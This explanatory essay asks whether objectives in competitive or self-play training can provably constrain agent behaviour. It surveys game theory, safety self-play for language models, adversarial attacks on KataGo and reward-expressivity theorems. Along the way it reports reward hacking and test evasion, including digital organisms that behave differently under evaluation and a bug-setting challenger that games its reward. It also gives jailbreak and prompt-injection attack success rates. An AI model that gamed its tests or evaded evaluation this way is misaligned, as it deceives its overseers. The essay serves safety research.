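# Can objectives in competitive environments provably constrain evolved behaviour?

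## What would it mean for an objective to provably constrain evolved behaviour?

In competitive training, a computer produces agents by setting candidates against one another and then keeping, copying or strengthening the ones that do well. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program that plays Go, a simulated animal or an AI model that writes code. The designer sets an objective, which is a quantity such as games won or food gathered, but rarely specifies what the agents should do at each moment. Designers hope that a well-chosen objective will also limit the winners' behaviour, meaning the actions they take as distinct from the score they get.

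Mathematics can sometimes support that hope with a guarantee, which is a theorem of the form "if these premises hold, behaviour has this property". A good record does not provide such a guarantee. A thousand matches without foul play are evidence about the next match, but an agent that fouls only against a kind of opponent it has not yet met would have the same record.

AI safety researchers took up the question because competition seems to weaken the link between objectives and behaviour. In the 2020 post *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo considered agents that acquire general intelligence by competing in rich simulated worlds, and predicted that their reward function (the rule that scores what they achieve) would not directly reward their most intelligent behaviour. For example, agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might form coalitions or invent ways of communicating to out-gather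 their rivals, although the reward function does not directly reward either. Ngo's 2021 follow-up, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, suggested that most approaches to safety rely on constructing a safe reward function, which may not work in this kind of training. Ngo offered this as a claim worth investigating, without endorsing it as stated. Settling it requires more precise definitions of evolution and competition.

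### Evolution, and two things called fitness

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, selection and inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's summary, in which individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring take after their parents in this respect. Darwin's example was a population of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, which spread through the population over many generations.

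The same process runs on a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to copy a data structure that serves as a genome, change some of its elements at random, and select among the copies. The variation operator is the step that makes new candidates from old ones. The classic example is random mutation, but a language model that rewrites programs can also serve as one.

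Selection on a computer takes two forms. A designer can write a fitness function, a rule that scores candidates and determines which ones the computer copies, much as a breeder chooses which horses to breed. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. Or the designer can leave out scoring and let self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. Programs that copy themselves faster become more common, as in nature.

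Biologists use "fitness" differently, to mean reproductive fitness, the number of copies or descendants that a type actually leaves. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* illustrates this with a fable about a mighty lion that rules his pride into old age but has zero fitness because he is sterile. A furtive, fertile lion at the edge of the pride is fitter, even if he dies young.

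The two notions differ whenever candidates can affect their own copying by a route the designer overlooked, even if the designer controls the copying. Lehman and colleagues report a case from the biologist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication. His system tested every new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they met those inputs, so they passed the test and multiplied outside it.

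Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, distinguishes the fitness that a biologist counts in a real population, the fitness that appears as a number in an equation, and an underlying tendency to leave offspring. This matters for proofs because a theorem about selection is about the number in the equation, and the counts can differ from that number by chance. In Abrams's example, the wind drops only one genotype's seeds on good soil one year, and only its rival's in another.

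### Competition as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, describes a contest by listing each player's options and what each player receives for every combination of choices. For two players with a few options each, a payoff table can show all of this. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first person wins a penny from the second; otherwise, the second wins a penny from the first. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

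A player who always shows heads in this game will soon lose. The sensible strategy is a mixed one, a choice at random with fixed probabilities, here one half for each side. If both players do this, neither can raise their average winnings by changing alone, and a set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, puts the condition for two-player zero-sum games as a pair of inequalities. Let R be the payoff to the first player, E the average over random choices, and μ\* and ν\* the two equilibrium strategies. Then for every alternative μ and ν,

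E[R(μ, ν\*)] ≤ E[R(μ\*, ν\*)] ≤ E[R(μ\*, ν)].

The left half of the line means that the first player gains nothing by leaving μ\*. The right half means the same for the second player, who wants R to be small.

Most contests of interest last more than one move. A Markov game models them by adding a shared state that the players' joint actions change step by step. In a game of tag on a grid, the state is the positions of the two players. Both move at once, and the chaser earns a point for catching the other. A strategy is now a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The equilibrium condition is the same as before, except that rewards are summed over all the steps.

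These definitions describe a contest but don't specify where the players come from. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions, a method that has worked very well for Go. Ngo notes that self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, which keeps the task suitably difficult. Coevolution is the more general case, in which each candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving. Foxes get faster because hares do, and foxes that stayed the same would catch fewer hares each generation. A score therefore doesn't measure ability on a fixed scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* makes the general point for biology that every strategy for leaving more offspring leads to a counter-strategy among competitors.

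Go has an enormous number of possible games, but its rules fix the legal moves before anyone plays. Open-ended evolution has no such list and no final goal, and new kinds of behaviour keep appearing. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) give the example of Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs share one computer memory. Its author, Thomas Ray, put in a single hand-designed replicator. Parasites evolved, and then hyperparasites that preyed on the parasites. A payoff table written at the start would have included neither. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe, and they leave the question open.

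### Rock, paper, scissors and a forbidden move

A small game shows where an objective can fail. Two players each choose rock, paper or scissors, and score +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The game also has a fourth move, F, which the designer regards as forbidden. It might represent crashing the opponent's program. F beats rock, paper and scissors, and draws with itself. The table gives the row player's score, and the column player's score is its negative.

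| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

With no rule against F, the only Nash equilibrium is that both players always choose it. The last column shows that this is an equilibrium, since against F, another F scores 0 and anything else scores −1. To see that there is no other, suppose that in some equilibrium one player, Ann, plays something other than F with probability a greater than zero. Her opponent Bob could then average a by always playing F, since he would win whenever she didn't play F and draw otherwise. Bob's equilibrium score must be at least that high, so Ann averages −a or worse. But Ann could always play F instead and never score below 0. She would therefore gain by changing alone, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

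Removing F changes the answer, because it leaves ordinary rock, paper, scissors. The only equilibrium of that game is for each player to choose each move with probability 1/3.

The four-move result arises because the table has no penalty for the forbidden move, F. The computer adds up the scores correctly, and good players get high ones. A designer could add a penalty for F, and the size needed can be calculated exactly.

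### The four links of a guarantee

Between a designer's wish and what a population ends up doing lie four separate claims. A full guarantee needs all of them.

1. Expression: the objective expresses the wanted conduct.
2. Solution: the objective's optimum, or the game's equilibrium, has that conduct.
3. Selection: the process of selection or training reaches that optimum or equilibrium and stays there.
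4. Persistence: the premises of the proof still hold as new behaviour appears.

The expression link fails most visibly. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world, hoping they would move with limbs or crawl like snakes. At first he scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, which was a poor measure of locomotion. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and simply fell over, because falling covers ground quickly in so short a test.

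The solution link is a mathematical question. An objective can penalise a behaviour the designer dislikes and still have the wrong optimum. For example, if the designer subtracts half a point for playing F, then F against F scores −½ while every other move against F still scores −1, so universal F remains an equilibrium.

Selection raises a different issue, because a population changes over time and may never reach the equilibrium. In the three-move game, it may circle the equal mixture endlessly. In the four-move game, it does settle, but on the forbidden move, F. If a fraction f of the population plays F, a player of F scores 1 − f on average against random opponents, while the population as a whole averages 0. F therefore does better than average until everyone plays it, and a process that copies high scorers will carry the population there. A theorem that this process converges would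 be true, but it would guarantee the forbidden behaviour rather than rule it out.

Persistence concerns whether a proven constraint still applies after evolution introduces new behaviours. A designer might, for example, prove a result about a game whose only moves are rock, paper and scissors. If the variation operator later produces a player that can make a fourth move, the theorem remains true of the three-move game but no longer applies to the population.

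Ecoffet and colleagues instead distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that the algorithm applies, and the agent incentives, which are the drives that a learning agent ends up with. A gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is a failure of expression. A payoff table leaves out agent incentives. In their example, human hunger served survival where food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. The drive stayed the same while the surroundings changed, so this is a failure of persistence.

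The following questions test these links. Zero-sum theory, formal specifications and penalties are relevant to expression and solution, while evolutionary theory and the study of coevolutionary algorithms are relevant to selection. Persistence matters most for open-ended evolution and for AI systems that design their successors.

### How strong a guarantee is

Two theorems that both seem to guarantee that agents will avoid F can guarantee very different things. The strongest kind of guarantee holds in every round of every run. For example, if the program that runs the match accepts only rock, paper and scissors, no agent can play F, however clever it is, as long as the program works as written and is the only way to make a move.

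A guarantee on average is much weaker. "Agents play F in at most one round in a hundred, on average" is true if every agent plays F once in a hundred rounds, but also if one agent in a hundred always plays F and the rest never do. Averages can also mislead about growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two offspring a year, but after four years the steady line has multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the alternating line by 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9.

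Many results in learning theory hold with high probability. Ding gives a typical one for two-player zero-sum Markov games. A computer estimates the rules of the game by drawing n simulated transitions for each combination of state and actions, then calculates a pair of strategies. If n is at least cH⁴ι/ε², then with probability at least 1 − p the pair is within ε of equilibrium, meaning that the two players' possible gains from switching strategies add up to no more than ε. Here H is the number of steps in the game, c is a constant, and ι is the logarithm of 2HSA/p, where S and A count states and actions. Reducing p takes relatively few extra samples because p appears only inside the logarithm, but halving ε takes four times as many samples.

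Such a theorem is about scores, and what it implies for behaviour depends on the game. In the four-move game, the implication is exact. If the players choose moves other than F with probabilities a and b, the gains they could make by switching add up to a + b. A pair within 0.01 of equilibrium therefore plays F at least 99 per cent of the time.

The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on whether it covers each round or all rounds together. A chance of at most one in a thousand that an agent ever plays F is a much stronger assurance than the same bound on each round. At that per-round limit, an agent would have a 63 per cent chance of playing F at least once in a thousand independent rounds.

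Guarantees in the limit describe where a process ends up if it runs for ever. An agent that plays F with probability 1/t in round t satisfies a guarantee that the probability of F goes to zero. On average, it still plays F about seven times in the first thousand rounds and about fourteen times in the first million, and the expected total grows without bound. An agent that plays F for a million rounds and then stops satisfies the same guarantee. Biologists meet this problem when they define fitness. The philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a measure that follows an organism's possible lines of descent as the number of generations increases without limit. On that measure, an organism whose every possible line eventually dies out has fitness zero, however long its descendants flourished first.

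## What does a zero-sum objective guarantee about how the players behave?

Zero-sum games have the strongest theory of any competitive setting, and most of it rests on the minimax theorem. Let R again be the payoff to the first player, who chooses strategy μ, while the second player chooses ν. In a form close to Ding's, the theorem is

max(μ) min(ν) E[R(μ, ν)] = min(ν) max(μ) E[R(μ, ν)].

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, a player loses nothing by committing to a strategy first, provided that players may choose their moves at random. Under optimal play, player 1's expected payoff is the same whichever player commits first and lets the other pick the most damaging reply. This payoff is called the value of the game.

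In plain rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose Ann plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Her average score is p − s against rock, s − r against paper, and r − p against scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative and Bob can choose the move that produces it. They are all zero only if r = p = s = 1/3. The most Ann can secure is therefore 0, which she does with the equal mixture. By symmetry Bob can secure 0 too, so the value of the game is 0. If Ann plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, Bob can win an average of a quarter of a point per round by always playing paper.

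An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. Ann doesn't need to know anything about Bob. Even if he had evolved for a million generations to beat her, he would still average 0. The same holds in zero-sum Markov games, where each state has its own value. The guarantee covers only the average score, so Ann may still lose ten rounds in a row. Against someone who always plays rock, she still averages 0, even though she could win every round by playing paper.

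### A harmful move that scores the same

We can add a move R′ that wins and loses exactly as rock does but also harms a bystander who isn't playing. R′ might represent a trading program that makes the same profit as its rival but crashes somebody else's server. The table gives the row player's score.

| | Rock | R′ | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| R′ | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
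| Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The rows for rock and R′ are identical, and so are their columns. Ann can therefore move any part of rock's 1/3 probability to R′ without changing anyone's score. If she plays R′ with probability x, rock with probability 1/3 − x, and paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, she still averages 0 against every opponent. Each x from 0 to 1/3 gives an equilibrium strategy, whichever x Bob uses. The players never harm the bystander if both use x = 0, but if both use x = 1/3, at least one of them does so in 5/9 of rounds, since both avoid R′ with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

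The minimax theorem holds in all these equilibria, and better play doesn't remove the harm. Selection on score alone doesn't favour rock over R′, so how often the winners harm the bystander depends on the starting population and chance.

Perfect players always use the harmful move R′ instead of rock if it has even a slight competitive advantage. Suppose R′ also wins a hundredth of a point against plain rock. The equal mixture of R′, paper and scissors is still an equilibrium, but rock now averages −1/300 against it instead of 0. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy for one player is a best reply to every equilibrium strategy for the other, so no equilibrium contains rock any more. Any advantage has this effect, however great the harm, because the payoff doesn't include the harm.

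### When the payoff scores the conduct

A zero-sum objective can constrain behaviour if one player wins by producing harm and the other loses by it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a game, in which an attacker writes a prompt and a defender replies. A reward model, a separate model that grades replies, gives −1 to an unsafe reply and a score from 0 to 1 to a safe one. The defender receives this score and the attacker receives its negative. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt.

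The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1, the lowest score in the game. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1. But a defender that refused every request would score at least 0, so the defender could do better by switching to refusal, which is impossible at equilibrium. The argument covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because it requires only that the attacker could send them.

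The conclusion depends on which replies the reward model scores as unsafe. If it does not detect some kind of harm, a reply with that harm may score as well as a harmless one, and the defender is in the same position as a player choosing between rock and R′. The theorem also assumes that refusal is always available and never scores below zero.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a defender that does this, the same reasoning shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least zero. It could average zero on a prompt by giving an excellent safe reply, worth +1, half the time and an unsafe one, worth −1, the other half. If no safe reply could score above zero, the reasoning would again show that every reply is safe, since nothing could offset an unsafe one.

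A defender that refuses every request also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, but it would be useless. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore add a training reward for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is safe or harmful, and a second depending on whether it was right to answer or refuse. A safe refusal of a harmless request scores the first amount minus the second, and a harmful answer to the same request scores the negative of that, so the proof carries over only if the first amount is larger. Training also includes rewards for matters such as format, which the researchers interpret as constraints on the strategies allowed. They state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one.

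The researchers trained five language models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, each playing both attacker and defender, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. By the end, the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time. Attacks from other sources succeeded much more often. On a fixed collection of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful replies to 74 per cent before training and 37 per cent after. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 68 to 21 per cent. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the Qwen model 76 per cent of the time before training and 66 per cent after.

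Competition did help the defender. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model against a fixed set of attacks, with the same extra training on ordinary conversation, it failed on 51 per cent of the disguised requests, compared with 37 per cent after self-play. Self-play also produced more varied attackers. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic for 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacker's attacks.

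*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested a defender trained by this method against three attacks that adapt to their target. PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, succeeded 37 and 40 per cent of the time, compared with 45 and 49 per cent against the original model. The third attack, GCG, fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Against the paper's own defender, which was trained in a game that is not zero-sum, PAIR, TAP and GCG succeeded 7, 10 and 25 per cent of the time. The zero-sum game therefore produced the weaker defender against PAIR and TAP. This doesn't contradict that game's safety theorem, which is about players at equilibrium, but it is a reason not to choose a training method by its equilibrium alone.

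### Paying one player to set problems for the other

Much recent self-play rewards one player for setting problems and the other for solving them. These games are usually not zero-sum, because a setter rewarded only when the solver fails could set impossible problems. Whether an equilibrium implies anything useful about the solver therefore depends on the setter's reward.

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train one language model as both a setter, which writes small training environments as computer programs, each with a hint, and a solver, which learns to solve them. In the version they analyse, the setter's reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it, a difference they call regret. The solver's reward is its score without the hint. The setter earns nothing for an environment that the solver has already mastered or one that is impossible,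 because the hint doesn't help in either case.

Their theorem is that at every equilibrium in which neither player randomises between whole strategies, the solver does as well as it can on every valid environment. The setter's regret must be zero at equilibrium, because otherwise the solver could improve by learning to act without the hint as it does with it. If any environment still had a gap between the hinted and unhinted scores, the setter could do better by setting only that one, so no environment has a gap.

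The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Whatever strategy the solver currently uses, the hint must raise its score to exactly the best score attainable without a hint, and a single strategy must be able to reproduce all this hinted behaviour without hints. The sets of environments and strategies are finite, and the setter cannot choose its hints strategically. In practice, hints sometimes misled the smaller models and lowered their scores.

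The reward used in training also differed from the theorem's. Regret made up 40 per cent of it, and the other 60 per cent favoured environments that the solver won between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The setter can therefore still earn reward from half-solved environments when regret is zero, so the theorem does not describe the game used in training. Training still worked well, with the largest model averaging 58.3 on eight held-out tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning, against 53.0 for the best method with fixed environments.

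Even in the ideal case, the theorem concerns only scores. "As well as possible" means achieving the highest average score that each environment's own checking program can give. If that program doesn't account for a harmful side effect, a solver that causes it can still be optimal, as in the game with R′.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable analysis. In its system, one language model plays both a challenger that plants bugs in real software and a solver that repairs them. If the solver fixes a bug in a fraction s of its attempts, the challenger's reward is 1 − 1.8s for s strictly between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The challenger's reward is therefore highest when the solver succeeds only rarely, and with eight attempts per bug the ideal success rate for the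 challenger is roughly 20 per cent.

A challenger can get that rate without setting a real problem. It can insert code that makes the program fail at random in about 80 per cent of runs, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find the insertion. The solver's best response is to leave the code alone, so its success rate stays at the challenger's ideal and it learns nothing. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. They acknowledge in a footnote that the term isn't strictly correct, since the solver could reduce the challenger's reward by making the code worse, though it has no incentive to do so.

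Banning random failures would not be enough, because the challenger could make success depend on a calculation that scrambles the text of each proposed repair. The same text would always give the same result, but the results would look random to the solver. Even a challenger with fewer powers could keep setting one narrow kind of problem and make it longer as the solver improves. It could use long multiplication, for example, because no solver can learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length.

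Rewarding the setter for regret, as *SPADE* does, blocks the simplest version of this trick, because no ordinary hint helps the solver predict a coin toss. The reward would not by itself stop the setter from posing a scrambled program with a hint that reveals the key. The solver would always succeed with the hint and fail without it, so the setter would keep earning a high reward. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the solver can match its hinted score without the hint.

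Wei and colleagues expect enough self-play to produce superhuman skill in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, but they do not want the players in the game between challenger and solver to explore the rules fully. They recommend tying the challenger to large amounts of real code and keeping it from moving far from its original instructions. With limited training of this kind, their model gained 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two standard tests of software repair. The challenger had not found its best strategy, and better play by it would have made the outcome worse, so the usual argument for equilibrium guarantees seems out of place here.

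### How far trained players fall short of ideal ones

Go is a much cleaner test of the zero-sum theory. Its rules are fixed, one side's win is the other's loss, and the score measures winning, which is exactly what the designer wants. If two players swap colours equally often, symmetry makes the value of the match zero, so an equilibrium player would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent. A player's shortfall from equilibrium is usually measured by its exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent could win from it. In rock-paper-scissors, when Ann plays rock half the time, her exploitability is a quarter of a point.

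A computer can find this number exactly for small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so with linear programming and averages the possible gains over all the players. The average is zero if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Go has about 10¹⁷² states, far too many for such a calculation. Researchers can instead train an adversary against a particular program. The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

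Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by self-play, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. The researchers used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, KataGo averaged about −0.94, whereas an equilibrium player would average at least 0.

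The adversary was a poor Go player and lost even to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to anticipate. The results therefore formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beat strong humans, and amateurs beat the adversary. Searching more positions before each move helped only partly, and KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million.

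In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences meant to repair the weakness, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, its win rate fell to 27 per cent, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work. The developer added the new attacks to the training as well, but another adversary then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move.

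The researchers also ran their own nine-round arms race, in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and a defender learned to resist. The final defender beat every earlier attacker at ordinary search settings, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against it even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The arms race therefore made attacks harder, particularly against a defender with plenty of time to search.

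As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. An adversary won 78 per cent of games against the new program with a version of the same ring attack, which made self-play a more likely cause of the weakness. The researchers suggest that a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly on rings.

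They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding a new one. In their arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defenders. They therefore see some hope in faster ways of generating varied attacks, and in training methods that keep a population of strategies or aim more directly at an equilibrium.

Work on language models gives some support for training against a changing opponent. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports large-scale self-play on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside their training rose almost steadily during self-play. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. These gains in robustness are real, but the tests use a limited set of attacks, whereas an equilibrium guarantee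 covers every opponent. KataGo's defenders also did well against attacks they had already met, but lost when researchers trained new ones.

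## Can specifications, penalties and constraints rule out unwanted behaviour?

Most designers, unlike those of a Go program, care how an agent wins as well as whether it wins, so they have to specify the behaviour they want. They can write it into the reward function, state it in a formal language, penalise violations, or set a limit on them. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these methods, and many of the theorems show what the method cannot do.

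### What a reward function can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One kind of task they studied is a list of acceptable policies. A reward captures the list if every policy on it gets the highest possible score and every other policy scores lower. They proved that some lists have no Markov reward that captures them.

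For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer accepts any policy that presses different colours in the two rooms. Let r₁ and g₁ be the rewards for pressing red and green in the first room, and r₂ and g₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable policies score r₁ + g₂ and g₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones score r₁ + r₂ and g₁ + g₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so if both acceptable policies get the maximum score, both unacceptable ones must get it too.

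Abel and colleagues give another example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The state contains only the agent's position, so the reward cannot depend on the previous move. A designer can fix such cases by adding memory to the state, such as a record of the colour pressed in the first room. In the four-move game, an ordinary reward can express "never play F" because the rule concerns single moves, but "play F at most once per match" needs a counter in the state.

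Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment or determines that none exists. They also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some tasks that no reward could express. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A follow-up, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives exact conditions under which a reward can express three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could have done.

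The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This limit matters more in competition because an agent's rivals are part of its environment, so a reward that captured the task against one generation of rivals may not capture it against the next.

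### Goals written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a richer language, which engineers first used to verify computer systems. Its formulas combine facts about the current state with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". A designer can require that a pendulum "eventually always" points up, or that a player "always" avoids F. The agent's task is to maximise the probability that its endless run satisfies the formula.

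Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL) usually cannot be learned with a guarantee. In an unknown environment, a learner can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many trials only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "No F in the first thousand rounds" meets this condition, but "never F" does not, because F could still occur after any fixed number of steps.

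Their counterexample is an agent with two buttons. Each press of one button leads to a good state with probability p, and each press of the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which. If it keeps pressing one for ever, it will eventually reach the state that button leads to, so the right choice is certain to succeed and the wrong one is certain to fail. But the chance of seeing any movement in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a thousand trials have only about a one in a thousand chance of showing the agent which button is which, and otherwise it has to guess. A designer who knew p could require enough trials, but without a lower limit on p, no fixed number is guaranteed to be enough.

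The theorem is about consequences that the agent has to discover. The designer can forbid F without any learning if it is a labelled button. But if F stands for every sequence of ordinary moves that crashes the opponent's program, the agent must learn which sequences do so, and any finite amount of training can miss a rare one.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) turns temporal goals into rewards averaged over the long run. Standard methods can then find the best policy in the limit, but with no guarantee at any finite time. Such translations are also easy to get wrong. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that Sadigh and colleagues proposed one in 2014 and that Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it in 2019.

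An opponent adds a further difficulty because it can hide parts of the game during training. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, study games in which one player, Max, tries to reach a target and the other, Min, tries to prevent it. Suppose one of Min's opening moves leads straight to the target. If Min always plays it during training, Max wins at once and never sees the rest of the game. Max then learns nothing useful for a real match, in which Min never plays that move.

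Asadi and colleagues therefore assume that both players help to explore the game, although each runs its own algorithm and keeps its information private. They also assume a known limit on a measure of the average time play takes to reach the target. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. A designer who controls both sides in self-play can arrange this cooperation. But independent agents under selection would gain nothing by revealing moves to a rival when they could save them for later.

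### How rarely a stand-in reward is safe

Designers who can't specify everything they want usually use a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the one room it omits is never enough to reverse a preference.

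This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. The first policy scores 1 for the owner and 0 on the two-room proxy, while the second scores ½ on both. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, but the owner prefers the first.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, however, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This second result applies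 to evolved programs of limited length, because they form a finite set, but it doesn't show that the designer's score is such a proxy.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One bad comparison makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves policies that training would never produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true score than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards are unhackable in this weaker sense. This guarantees that the best policy under a corrected reward has a true score at least as high as the reference policy's, but it doesn't rule out particular behaviour. If the reference player uses F in a tenth of its rounds,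 a player with an equally good true score may do so too.

### Why some adjustments cannot remove an equilibrium

Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, and one popular method provably does not change the task's solution. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever play moves from s to s′, where γ < 1 is the agent's discount factor per step. Over an endless run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no player can affect.

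Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping doesn't change a single agent's best policies. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to games in 2011. The shaping shifts all of a player's total scores by the same constant, so a strategy is a best reply afterwards if and only if it was one before. The game's Nash equilibria therefore stay the same.

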